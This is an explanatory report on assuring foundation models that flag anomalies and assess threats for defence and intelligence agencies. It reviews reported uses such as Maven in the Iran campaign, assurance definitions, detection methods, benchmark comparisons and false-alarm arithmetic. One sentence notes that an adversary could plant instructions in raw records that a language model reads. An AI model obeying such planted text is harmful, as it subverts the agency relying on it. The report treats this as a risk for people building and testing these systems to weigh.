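# Assurance of foundation models that detect anomalies and assess threats in national security

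## What are these systems, and what does it mean to assure them?

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and others put to many uses. The best known are language models such as Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Others process images or time series, which are measurements ordered in time, such as a ship's successive positions. Defence, intelligence and security agencies have begun to use foundation models to search more data than their analysts could read and to help judge which anomalies in it are dangerous. Assurance means gathering evidence that such a system is fit for an agency's intended use, and telling the people who will rely on it what that evidence leaves uncertain. What counts as good evidence depends on the model's task.

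### Flagging, assessing and acting

An agency can give a model any of three jobs. The model can flag anomalies, which are observations that depart from what is expected in their context. It can assess threats by estimating how likely an actor or event is to cause harm, and how much. It can also recommend or take steps to prevent that harm. This is usually called threat mitigation, and it ranges from a second look by a patrol aircraft to an interception.

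Most large merchant ships carry a transponder that broadcasts the ship's identity, position and course to anyone in range. Suppose a tanker's signal stops mid-voyage and returns eighteen hours later. That is an anomaly, and a detector that flags it has worked correctly. The master may have switched the transponder off to take on sanctioned oil from another ship unseen, or to avoid pirates who could use the broadcast to find him. The transponder may also have failed, or the satellite may have missed its signal because so many ships were transmitting at once. The gap looks the same in every case, so assessing the threat requires other evidence, such as who owns the ship or whether satellite radar images show a second ship alongside.

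A strange login can also have an innocent explanation. An analyst's account might sign in at three in the morning from a city where the agency has no office. Somebody may have stolen the password, or the analyst may be there on leave and awake late. The leave calendar would settle most of the question, but the login record doesn't include it.

A good score at flagging anomalies is little evidence that a system assesses threats well. Evaluators can check a detector against a list of known gaps in known ship tracks. To check an assessment, they need to know what the ships were really doing, and for most ships nobody ever finds out.

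A hypothetical coastguard system does all three jobs. It screens the tracks of all the ships crossing a large sea area every day, nearly all of them harmless. A time-series model flags the tracks that look unusual. A language model then reads each flagged track together with ownership records, port calls and old reports, and writes a short assessment with a probability that the ship is a threat. The assessment ends with a recommendation to ignore the ship, keep watching it or send a patrol, and an officer decides which to do.

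### What agencies have announced and what they run

Most of what is public about real systems comes from the United States, and it mixes announcements with reports of use.

GenAI.mil is in operation. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, called the Department of War since September 2025) opened the platform to its staff in December 2025, with Gemini as the first model. By May 2026 more than 1.3 million people had used it, according to the department's own press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that ChatGPT and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, became available there on 31 August. The department has cleared all three models for Impact Level 5, its highest grade for sensitive but unclassified data. The work officials describe for ChatGPT is planning, policy, logistics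 and administration, including filling in travel forms. None of that is anomaly detection or threat assessment. Announcements can also come well before use. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, dates the partnership to bring ChatGPT to GenAI.mil to early February, nearly seven months before staff could log on.

On present evidence, the agreements of 1 May 2026 should be classed as announcements. The Pentagon first named seven companies that would put their models on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, SpaceX, NVIDIA and the start-up Reflection. Oracle joined later the same day (Breaking Defense, 2026). The War Department release covers "lawful operational use" at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the levels above GenAI.mil's, and promises better data synthesis and decision support. The release establishes that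 this use is permitted and intended, but it doesn't name a mission or show that any of the eight companies' models is being used for one.

The best-documented case of a foundation model doing something close to threat assessment is in the Maven Smart System, a data platform that Palantir runs for the Pentagon. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and intercepted communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Claude was part of it until this autumn. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, which relays BBC interviews, gives the clearest account of the workflow. Analysts looked through satellite pictures and drone footage in Maven. The data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors.

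The boldest claims about Maven concern Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. (The Pentagon dates its end to 5 May, according to LaPorta's *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict*, though operations in Iran continued.) An article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary outlet, says that US Central Command used Claude through Maven "to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours". The news reporting supports a weaker claim. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) cites the Washington Post, whose sources said that the system suggested "hundreds" of targets during the preparations, with coordinates and a ranking by importance. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) also gives the figure of 1,000, but as the number of targets that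 US forces hit on the first day. The War on the Rocks article seems to have treated the number of targets hit as the number the software proposed.

Public evidence of Claude's role comes mostly from unnamed sources, though many of them have spoken to different newsrooms. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed on video that his forces use "a variety of advanced AI tools". In a fuller quotation printed by Asia Times, he added that the tools help them "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". He did not name a product in these remarks. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal account that Claude was used for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. The BBC's sources included former defence officials and contractors who work on AI for the Pentagon. When the BBC asked the department about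 this in October, an official answered that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", which implies that it had used them (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline's repost of the BBC's story).

It is therefore fair to conclude that a language model inside Maven helped officers find and rank targets in a war, but how much of the work it did is less certain. Defense One (2026) cautions that Claude was only one component of a larger system, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says the exact use of Maven in Iran is unclear. Leading members of the House Armed Services Committee told NOTUS that they had no clear picture either (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*).

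According to both press reports and officials, software proposes targets and commanders choose which to act on. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", KTVZ reported. His statement doesn't settle how much the proposals influence commanders' choices. By May, some congressional Democrats were asking the Pentagon whether AI had been partly at fault for a US strike that hit an Iranian school, according to ABC17 News.

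There is less evidence that other models have been used. In June, one senior Pentagon official claimed that US forces had used Grok in strikes on Iran, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026), which carried the Anadolu agency's report. Chatham House notes that NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, but the purchase alone does not show that NATO has used it.

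The US intelligence uses collected by ExecutiveBiz (2026) are mostly plans. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, wants "AI coworkers" that help analysts draft and edit judgements, sort incoming material, and identify trends for people to review. The National Security Agency is also exploring this kind of sorting, or triage. The Defense Intelligence Agency is refitting its chatbot, ChatDIA, to connect with outside applications, and intends to build agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps by themselves. Triage is the same task as flagging, and drafting judgements comes close to threat assessment, even if, as Ellis said, the coworkers will not do the thinking.

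### What assurance covers

The definition with the most thought behind it for this setting comes from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, define AI assurance as the "portfolio of processes required to evaluate and communicate", again and again over the system's life, how far a given system meets three conditions:

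- it "does everything it says it is going to do, and nothing it shouldn't do";
- it complies with the values of the organisation that deploys it and upholds established ethical principles;
- it is legally compliant and suits the specific context of deployment.

Under this definition, assurance produces a statement of degree that other people can read and dispute. The people Powell and Oswald interviewed broadly agreed that it does not involve eliminating risk, setting rigid rules for developers, or ranking systems against one another by number. Some officials disliked the word "assurance" because it can give false confidence when nobody spells out the remaining risk. The study draws on 28 interviews and one industry workshop from mid-2023. Detailed advice on language models was outside its scope, but the definition doesn't depend on any one technology and remains useful.

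It is easy to mistake testing for the whole of assurance. A test shows how a system performed on certain data on a certain day. In the hypothetical ship watch, the coastguard might run the model on last year's tracks and count how many known smugglers it flagged. Whether that result says anything about next winter, when the smugglers may use other routes, is a further question, and answering it takes argument and other kinds of evidence. US policy draws the line in the same place. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, makes assurance one of four pillars of its policy on AI in national security, and puts testing, evaluation, validation and verification among the measures that serve it. (The usual abbreviation for the four is TEVV. Verification checks a system against its specification, validation against its real purpose.)

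Cybersecurity is also only one part of assurance. The memorandum defines "AI security" separately, as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, which means keeping their contents secret, unaltered and available to those who need them. A coastguard's ship-monitoring model could be fully protected in all three ways and still miss most smugglers.

The boundary between assurance and legal compliance is less clear. Powell and Oswald define assurance twice, and the definition in their executive summary omits the reference to law. Their interviewees also disagreed, some seeing performance and security as the core of assurance and others legal and ethical checks. A workable reading is that assurance provides evidence that lawyers can use to make their decisions. For instance, to judge whether an intrusion into privacy is proportionate, they need to know what data went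 into the system and what came out, and assurance can provide that information. Whether a system is lawful is a separate question from whether it is accurate or useful.

The White House memorandum requires AI systems in national security to have four properties, and it defines each of them.

| Property | Definition in the memorandum | In the hypothetical ship watch |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" | It flags the tracks it should, day after day, in the waters and with the data feeds the coastguard planned for |
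| Robustness | The ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including conditions outside those intended | It still works when a storm reroutes all traffic or someone jams satellite navigation |
| Steerability | The ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives | The coastguard can shift it from smuggling to the sabotage of cables, and its outputs follow |
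| Controllability | The ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it as needed | The officer can see what it flagged, overrule it and take it out of service |

Whoever applies these definitions has the hard task of specifying the "given conditions", without which reliability has no meaning, and choosing the "level of performance" that robustness maintains. No finite set of tests can fully establish robustness outside intended conditions, because nobody can list all such conditions. Unlike the Turing definition, the assurance pillar includes no duty to communicate what remains uncertain. It adds a requirement, absent from the Turing definition, that no company or adversary be able to disable, degrade or materially change a system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

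MeriTalk reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" in official papers, but leaves the statutory definition of AI unchanged for now. Offices and policies may therefore appear under new names in newer US documents.

### Where foundation models break with older practice

The Pentagon has fielded AI for years, and it built its testing practices around systems that, in the words of War on the Rocks, "do one task and stay fixed". For example, a program that finds aircraft in satellite images gives one kind of answer, so testers can collect images, mark the aircraft and count the program's mistakes. That count remains valid as long as the program and the images stay the same.

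A foundation model does many tasks. In the ship watch, the same language model reads a registry entry in Greek, compares it with a port record, writes the assessment and answers the officer's question about the ship's insurer. Good performance on one of these tasks is weak evidence of good performance on the others. After deployment, users also give the model new tasks that the tests did not cover.

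Foundation models also change often; developers update frontier models, the most capable of their day, every few months. A test report may therefore describe a version that is no longer running, and someone has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

An outside supplier usually holds the things an evaluator would most like to see: the training data and the weights, which are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does. If the coastguard can't inspect the training data, it can't tell whether the model was trained on its test tracks, which would make the test worthless. A government official told Powell and Oswald that the origin of data was the "biggest issue" with AI from third parties. Powell and Oswald also found suppliers reluctant to share information for fear of losing trade secrets. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the agency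 holds the weights and can freeze the version, but it seldom gets the training data.

Claude's removal from Maven illustrates this dependence. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Hegseth set a six-month deadline for removing the company's products. He also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that a federal appeals court upheld on 25 September, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using Claude about a month after the deadline. "These things are not just plug and play," said Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, in the report that MyJoyOnline carried.

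*Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, has since told CBS that the change did not disrupt operations. Sankar has an interest in saying so because his company sells the platform. Even if he is right, his statement covers only continuity of service. The Pentagon would have to test afresh whether Maven without Claude picks out the same targets and gets as many of them right.

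## How does a foundation model detect an anomaly, and how well does it do so?

A detector built on a foundation model scores each piece of incoming data by how unusual it is and flags anything that scores above a threshold. Developers can base the score on the model's errors in forecasting, its errors in rebuilding data it has already seen, the probability it gives the data, its internal representation of the data, or its answer to a direct question. Each method misses different anomalies, so an official needs to know which one a system uses.

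On public test data, foundation models used without adaptation often detect anomalies no better than simple statistical detectors. Models built or adapted for the task do better, but on data from several sensors at once they can still do worse than a method that long predates modern AI.

### Errors in forecasting

The model reads the recent past and predicts the next value. The detector then compares the prediction with what happened:

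score = |observed − predicted| / usual error

In the hypothetical ship watch, the model predicts that a tanker will report 14 knots, and its predictions for such ships are usually off by 0.8 knots. The tanker reports 9 knots. The score is |9 − 14| / 0.8 = 6.25, so the error is more than six times its usual size. Dividing by the usual error lets the same threshold work for different kinds of ship. A five-knot error would score much lower for a fishing boat, whose speed changes all day and is harder to predict.

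Somebody still has to decide how high a score should raise an alarm. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) makes that choice easier to understand by converting the score into a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that the system flags. It uses conformal prediction, which in its simplest form ranks a new error among past ones. Suppose the coastguard has kept 999 scores from ordinary traffic, and three are at least as high as the tanker's 6.25. The tanker's score is then among the top 4 of 1,000, and its p-value, the chance that harmless traffic would score so high, is 0.004. If the coastguard flags everything with a p-value of 0.01 or less, it should flag about 1 in 100 harmless observations. That holds only while current traffic resembles the stored traffic, so the method weights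 past errors differently, learning the weights from how earlier predictions turned out.

Forecasting detectors typically fail because the forecast adapts to the anomaly. Suppose the tanker stays at 9 knots. Its first slow report scores 6.25, but each later forecast uses more 9-knot readings. Once those readings fill the model's input window, the model predicts 9 knots and the score drops to nearly zero. If the window holds 100 readings and the ship reports once a minute, an officer who checks the current scores two hours later will see nothing unusual. So the system has to keep the early alarm open until somebody has dealt with it.

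### Errors in reconstruction

A model can also detect anomalies by hiding part of a recording, reconstructing it from the rest, and comparing the result with the original. The TimeRadar model (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) does this several times, hiding different parts each time. Its anomaly score is the squared error of the average reconstruction plus the spread among the reconstructions, on the reasoning that a model's reconstructions vary more when the data are abnormal. For a yes-or-no decision, a statistical routine called SPOT sets the threshold.

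All this assumes that anomalies are hard to rebuild, but smooth ones are easy. Suppose a tanker turns by a degree or two every few minutes until it is heading for a different coast. Every stretch of its track is a gentle curve, so a model given the points on either side of a hidden stretch can fill it in almost perfectly. The error stays low and the detector raises no alarm. A large pre-trained model is especially good at this because it has been trained on so many gentle curves. Kim, Yoon and colleagues, in *Complexity- and Statistics-Guided Anomaly Detection in Time Series Foundation Models*, found that such models can rebuild normal and abnormal data with similar accuracy, often where slow variation is a strong part of the signal. This is mostly true of the tracks of large merchant ships.

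*Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Lan, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite error. A harmless but intricate pattern that the model has not seen before is hard to reconstruct, so it sets off a false alarm. A survey ship sailing back and forth in tight lines to map the seabed could cause such an alarm.

To avoid both errors, they train a model to judge each stretch of data against the rest of the same recording, an approach they call relative context discrepancy. They illustrate the idea with two signals. In one, a spike interrupts a repeating square wave, so the spike is the anomaly. In the other, a square wave interrupts a series of repeating spikes, so the square wave is the anomaly. A model that has memorised which shapes are normal must get one of these signals wrong.

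To teach their model, TimeRCD, to make this comparison, Lan and colleagues generated 2.5 billion points of artificial data. Their program gave each series its own regular pattern and linked some series so that a change in one affected others. It then disrupted the pattern in one or more ways, chosen from over 20 such as a change in frequency, and recorded where each disruption occurred. The same shape is therefore normal in some series and abnormal in others. TimeRCD learns from these data to fill in hidden stretches and to label anomalous moments, but in use it only labels anomalies.

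In an experiment on the UCR benchmark, a model's performance depended heavily on which of its outputs was used to detect anomalies. Lan and colleagues measured performance by VUS-PR, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) with the detection rate over all thresholds and has a maximum of 100. The model scored 33.6 when they used its anomaly labels and 4.1 when they used its reconstruction errors. A model trained only to label, and not to reconstruct, scored 5.9. Training on reconstruction therefore improved the labels, even though reconstruction error was itself a poor way to detect anomalies.

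Relative context also has a weakness, which Lan and colleagues acknowledge. If anomalies fill much of the window, the model starts to treat them as normal. For example, if a ship had been circling over a cable for most of the recorded period, the model would treat the circling as normal behaviour.

### Low probability and distance from normal cases

Some models give a probability for every possible next value instead of a single forecast. The detector gives less probable observations higher scores, usually by taking the negative logarithm of the probability. This can catch anomalies that forecast error misses. Suppose ships near a port either hold 14 knots or slow to 8 to take on a pilot, in roughly equal numbers. A model that forecasts a single speed may predict 11, the average. A ship doing 11 knots would then have a forecast error of zero, although ships there hardly ever travel at that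 speed. A model that gives probabilities can assign high probability to both 8 and 14 knots and low probability to 11.

GeoTrackNet, a ship-track detector from 2021, uses a neural network to learn the probabilities of ship movements and takes location into account when classifying them as abnormal (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2025, *AIS-LLM*). Location matters because a sharp turn is routine in a harbour approach but odd in mid-ocean. The method's limit is that it detects rare movements, whether or not they are harmful. It can flag a harmless ship on its first voyage to a new port and miss a smuggler who follows the ferry lane at ferry speed.

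Another group of methods uses the model's embeddings rather than its output. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents an input internally. The detector stores the embeddings of normal cases and scores a new case by its distance from them. It can also use an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate one case from the rest; unusual cases need fewer splits. The threshold comes from the scores of normal cases, as with forecast errors. These methods fail when normal and abnormal data have similar embeddings, which can easily happen if the model learned to represent data for forecasting, because the difference may not matter for that task.

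### Asking a language model

An agency can also show the data to a language model and ask whether anything looks unusual. The input can be a log, a list of numbers or, for a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text), a photograph or a plotted track. The score can be a number the model writes in its answer or the probability it gives to the word "yes", and the agency sets a threshold on either. This method is useful because a language model can use facts a speed forecast leaves out, such as a note that the ship is towing a barge.

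Raw numbers are a weak point for language models. *RATFM* (2025) compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with foundation models made for time series. GPT-4o received each series as text in its prompt and was worse at finding the anomalies. The paper suggests that it struggled to pick out patterns in long strings of digits. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but it does support the division of labour in the hypothetical ship watch, where a time-series model flags the tracks and the language model reads the documents. A language model that reads raw records can also mistake text in them for an instruction, so an adversary could plant instructions there.

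### Do foundation models beat simpler detectors?

*Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Uray, Messineo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether TimesFM, a forecasting model from Google, could find anomalies in a water-treatment plant without any training on that plant. Researchers call this zero-shot use. The data came from SWaT, a public dataset with 11 days of readings from 51 channels, such as sensors. The first seven days are normal and the last four contain the anomalies.

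TimesFM handles one channel at a time, so Uray and colleagues had it forecast each channel from the previous 100 readings, added up the errors, and flagged moments when the total was high. As a second detector, they passed its embeddings to an isolation forest trained on the seven normal days. They scored both detectors by F1, which combines precision P and detection rate R as 2PR / (P + R) and reaches 1 only if P and R are both 1.

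The embeddings gave an F1 of 0.480. For comparison, Uray and colleagues quote an earlier paper's scores for simpler detectors. Random guessing gave 0.218, and a detector that measures only the overall size of the readings gave 0.782. The best of these detectors, at 0.833, used principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method more than a century old. PCA finds the few combinations of channels that account for most of the variation on normal days, and the detector scores each new moment by how badly those combinations reproduce it.

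Forecast errors did even worse, with Uray and colleagues reporting an F1 close to zero. That figure is hard to reconcile with their statement that they chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the test data. A threshold low enough to flag every moment would have done about as well as random guessing, so the best threshold should have scored at least about 0.2. The pattern of the errors is more informative than the figure. The errors rose sharply where an anomaly began and ended, and fell to almost nothing in between, as with the tanker that stays at 9 knots. PCA avoids this because its model of normal operation stays fixed after training.

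Uray and colleagues conclude that the forecasting model is better suited to finding when a system's behaviour changes. That would be useful in the ship watch, where an officer wants to know when a ship began to behave differently. Their negative result covers one model on one dataset. They point out that another detector, ChronosAD, which uses embeddings from a different forecasting model, Chronos, has reportedly done well on many datasets.

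Broader evidence supports the same conclusion, however. In *When Foundation Models Are One-Liners*, Zhu, Carpentier and Verbeke (2026) tested five families of time-series models, including TimesFM and Chronos, at several sizes and input lengths. The models did not perform significantly differently from simple methods when their forecasting or reconstruction errors were used as the anomaly score. Zhu and colleagues call current ways of using these models for anomaly detection insufficient.

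TimeRCD is better evidence for foundation models because its developers built it to detect anomalies. Lan and colleagues compared it with eight detectors that had trained on each dataset, while TimeRCD had trained on none. Over 16 datasets and four measures, TimeRCD came first in 35 of 64 comparisons, but its success depended heavily on the number of channels in the data. It had a higher F1 than a PCA detector on eight of the 11 single-channel datasets and a lower F1 on all five datasets with many channels.

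| Dataset | Source of the data | TimeRCD (F1 × 100) | PCA detector | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | Spacecraft | 34.5 | 38.3 | 33.0 |
| SMAP | Spacecraft | 25.4 | 38.9 | 26.1 |
| PSM | Servers | 28.3 | 30.3 | 28.5 |
| SMD | Servers | 53.8 | 57.2 | 24.3 |
| SWaT | Water-treatment plant | 34.4 | 56.0 | 54.6 |

Which detector does better depends partly on the measure. When scored by VUS-PR, TimeRCD beat the PCA detector on PSM and SMD but lost on the other three datasets. PCA also had an advantage because it was trained on each dataset. An agency that has just put sensors in a new place has no data to train on, so TimeRCD might be its best option. A coastguard with years of stored tracks does have such data, and each track has several channels (latitude, longitude, speed and course).

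He and colleagues report a clearer win for TimeRadar, which also had not trained on the test datasets. They measure AUC-P, roughly a detector's precision averaged over all detection rates. Across eight datasets, TimeRadar averaged 32.7 out of 100, while CATCH, the best of the deep networks trained on each dataset, averaged 18.6. But two datasets, SWaT and SWAN, account for 87 per cent of that lead. On the other six, TimeRadar averaged 18.5 and CATCH 16.2.

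The SWaT comparison also looks odd. CATCH scored 23.5 on AUC-R, a measure of how well a detector ranks anomalies above normal data, while guessing would score 50. It must usually have rated normal moments as more suspicious than anomalous ones. Reversing its scores would have produced 76.5, not far below TimeRadar's 83.3. The main comparison includes no PCA detector or isolation forest, so it can't show whether TimeRadar beats them.

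A model detects anomalies better when it is given a little data from the place where it will work. The detector in *RATFM* finds a stored example that resembles the current series and gives the model the example and what came next. In the ship watch, the example could be an earlier passage by a similar tanker on the same route. Two foundation models did better on every measure with such examples than zero-shot. Extra training on data from other fields made no substantial difference, which suggests that the examples help because they are relevant. The paper's results also conflict with the findings of Zhu and colleagues on unadapted models, which outperformed other existing methods in the *RATFM* tests.

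Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Normality Constraint Learning*, get a similar benefit from just five normal samples. Their add-on leaves the foundation model unchanged. It finds the main ways in which the embeddings of the normal samples vary, and learns to pull the model's output towards them. The output then fits anomalies less well, so their errors grow. Across eight foundation models and ten datasets, this raised VUS-PR by 41 per cent on average. The scores were still low, with the models' averages rising from between 18 and 28 out of 100 to between 28 and 34. The 41 per cent is also measured against the same models without the add-on, so it does not show how the adapted models would compare with PCA.

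Comparing scores from different papers doesn't settle the matter either. Zhou and colleagues report a VUS-PR of 59.8 for unadapted Chronos on SWaT, while Lan and colleagues report a VUS-PR of 16.4 for Chronos on a dataset of the same name. The two groups may have used different versions of the model, prepared the data differently or computed the errors over different windows. Some scoring rules in this field are also flawed. Only comparisons made within one study, under one set of choices, deserve much weight. An agency should therefore run a PCA detector, trained on its own normal data, beside any foundation model it is considering. The test is inexpensive, and if the foundation model doesn't outperform PCA, the agency has little reason to accept the extra cost and the dependence on a supplier.

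### Ship tracks

Park and colleagues tested a foundation model on data from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the ships' transponder network, which is the kind of data the hypothetical coastguard uses. Their system, AIS-LLM, combines a time-series network with Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight language model. It receives each ship's track both as numbers and as a short written description. It predicts where the ship will go, classifies its behaviour as normal or anomalous, estimates the risk of a collision and writes an explanation.

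The tracks for the anomaly test came from the waters around Piraeus, the port of Athens, with 1,800 for training and 451 for testing. AIS-LLM had a precision of 0.66, a recall of 0.44 and an F1 of 0.53. It missed more than half of the anomalies, and about a third of its alarms were false. This was still the best result of the five models compared. DLinear, a simple linear model, had almost the same precision at 0.65 but found only a third of the anomalies.

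Park and colleagues created all of those anomalies by altering the position, heading or speed in parts of normal tracks, so that they would know the right answer. Their figures measure how well AIS-LLM finds changes that a program made, and a smuggler's behaviour may look nothing like those changes.

In preparing the data, they also removed much of what a coastguard would want to see. They dropped messages that showed speeds above 30 knots, ships at anchor and everything within a nautical mile of the coast. These steps are sensible for predicting the routes of merchant ships, but they exclude fast smuggling boats and landings on a beach. They also cut each track in two wherever the signal stopped for long enough (30 minutes according to the main text, 305 according to the appendix). A tanker that went silent for eighteen hours would therefore appear as two separate voyages, with no record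 of the gap. The system also works from only 18 readings at a time. At one a minute, that is too short to reveal a ship that leaves its lane gradually over several hours.

Officers should also treat the written explanations with caution. Park and colleagues trained the language model on explanations that a set of rules had generated from the tracks, their anomaly labels and their collision risk. In use, the model writes from the numerical results of the rest of the system. If it reports no abnormal behaviour, it is restating the detector's result, and the officer should not count this as a second opinion. The sample explanation in the paper also contradicts itself, because it puts a ship on a "stable southeastward course" and then says that the ship turned from a heading of 330° to one of 285°, both of which are roughly north-west.

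### How close the tests come to security work

These scores come from stand-in data rather than live security missions. Even Zhou and colleagues, some of whom work at China's National University of Defense Technology, used public datasets from sources such as spacecraft, servers and industrial plants. These datasets can reveal a basic fault in a method, such as a forecast that adapts to an anomaly. They are a poor guide to how many threats a system would catch, because smugglers try to look normal, and equipment faults involve no such deception.

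The time-series scores are also little help in judging how well a model handles logs and images. A language model that sorts security alerts has to understand what a command or an error message means, and a vision-language model that examines X-rays of shipping containers has to recognise objects in clutter. An agency that wants to use a model for one of these jobs needs to test the model on the agency's own alerts or X-rays, using cases for which it already knows the correct answer.

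The time-series result closest to a security task is TimeRadar's on CICIDS, a dataset of network traffic that contains computer intrusions. He and colleagues report an AUC-R of 82.8, which means the model rated a moment of attack as more suspicious than a normal one about five times out of six. Its AUC-P was 0.38 out of 100, so averaged over all detection rates, only about 1 in 260 of the moments it flagged belonged to an attack. That AUC-P was still the best in the comparison, and nearly four times that of a detector with almost no ability to rank attacks above normal moments. Attacks are so rare in these data that even a model that ranks them well raises mostly false alarms.

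## How few false alarms are needed, and can testing show that the system achieves it?

The hypothetical ship watch screens 100,000 tracks a day, of which 10 are real threats. If it catches nine of the ten, and the coastguard wants at least half of the alarms to be real, it can raise no more than about nine false alarms a day, a false-alarm rate of about 9 in 100,000. A test can support a claim that strict, but only with tens of thousands of harmless tracks from different ships. The claim that the system catches nine threats in ten is harder to support, because agencies rarely have many confirmed threats to test on, and most of those are threats that somebody caught.

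### Precision when threats are rare

Suppose a supplier offers the coastguard a detector with a 90 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. On a typical day it would flag 9 of the 10 threats and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless tracks. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real threats, would be about 9 / 1,009, or 0.9 per cent.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let b be the base rate (the share of all cases that are real threats), D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate:

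precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

In the ship watch, the base rate b is 0.0001. Precision reaches one half when real and false alarms are equally common, which means (1 − b)F = bD. If the detection rate D is 0.9, the false-alarm rate F must be about 0.00009, or 9 in 100,000.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Threats flagged a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
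| 0.009% | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 9 | 90% |

Raising the detection rate hardly improves precision. If the supplier's detector caught all ten threats but still flagged 1 per cent of harmless tracks, precision would rise only from 0.9 to 1.0 per cent. Halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double precision.

The argument comes from computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. One record in 50,000 then belongs to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught all of these records would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. (The paper misprints this share as 0.66 per cent instead of 66 per cent.) If it caught only 70 per cent of them, 58 per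 cent of its alarms would be real. Axelsson doubted that even rule-based detectors, widely considered the least prone to false alarms, could reach 1 in 100,000 and still catch half of all intrusions. He had to assume the base rate because measurements were hard to find, and most agencies are in the same position today. If the ship watch faced 5 threats a day instead of 10, 33 per cent of its alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of 9 in 100,000.

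A supplier who quotes a false-alarm rate also has to give its unit, such as per reading or per track. Suppose each ship reports once a minute and the detector flags 1 per cent of harmless readings. It would raise about 14 false alarms per ship per day, and almost every ship would trigger at least one. If the errors were independent, keeping the rate per track at 9 in 100,000 would require a rate per reading of about 1 in 16 million. The errors are not independent, because one odd manoeuvre affects many readings.

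The system as a whole has to meet the target, but each model in it does not. The time-series model could flag 1 per cent of harmless tracks, and if the language model then cleared 99.1 per cent of those false alarms, the system would raise false alarms on 9 in 100,000 harmless tracks. But the language model will also clear some real threats. If each model catches 90 per cent of the threats it receives, the system catches 81 per cent. Testers have to measure the language model on tracks that the time-series model has flagged, because those are harder to clear than ordinary traffic.

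The precision the coastguard needs depends on how long a check takes and how much harm a missed threat does. At ten minutes a check, the supplier's 1,009 alarms would take 168 hours a day, the work of 21 officers on eight-hour shifts. Eighteen alarms would take three hours. A stricter threshold might catch only 6 of the 10 threats but raise only 10 false alarms. If missing a threat is as bad as wasting 1,000 checks, the supplier's threshold is as bad as 2,000 wasted checks a day and the stricter one as bad as 4,010. If a miss is only as bad as 100 wasted checks, the totals are 1,100 and 410. A coastguard looking for bombs might therefore accept a precision of 0.9 per cent and hire the officers, but one looking for untaxed cigarettes should not.

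### What an ROC curve leaves out

Developers often report a detector's performance as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The base rate affects neither axis, so the curve is the same for a port where half the ships are smuggling and for a sea where one in 10,000 is.

The scale of the graph adds to the problem. If the horizontal axis is 10 centimetres long, a false-alarm rate of 9 in 100,000 lies about a hundredth of a millimetre from its left edge, so nearly everything visible on the graph describes thresholds that the ship watch could never use.

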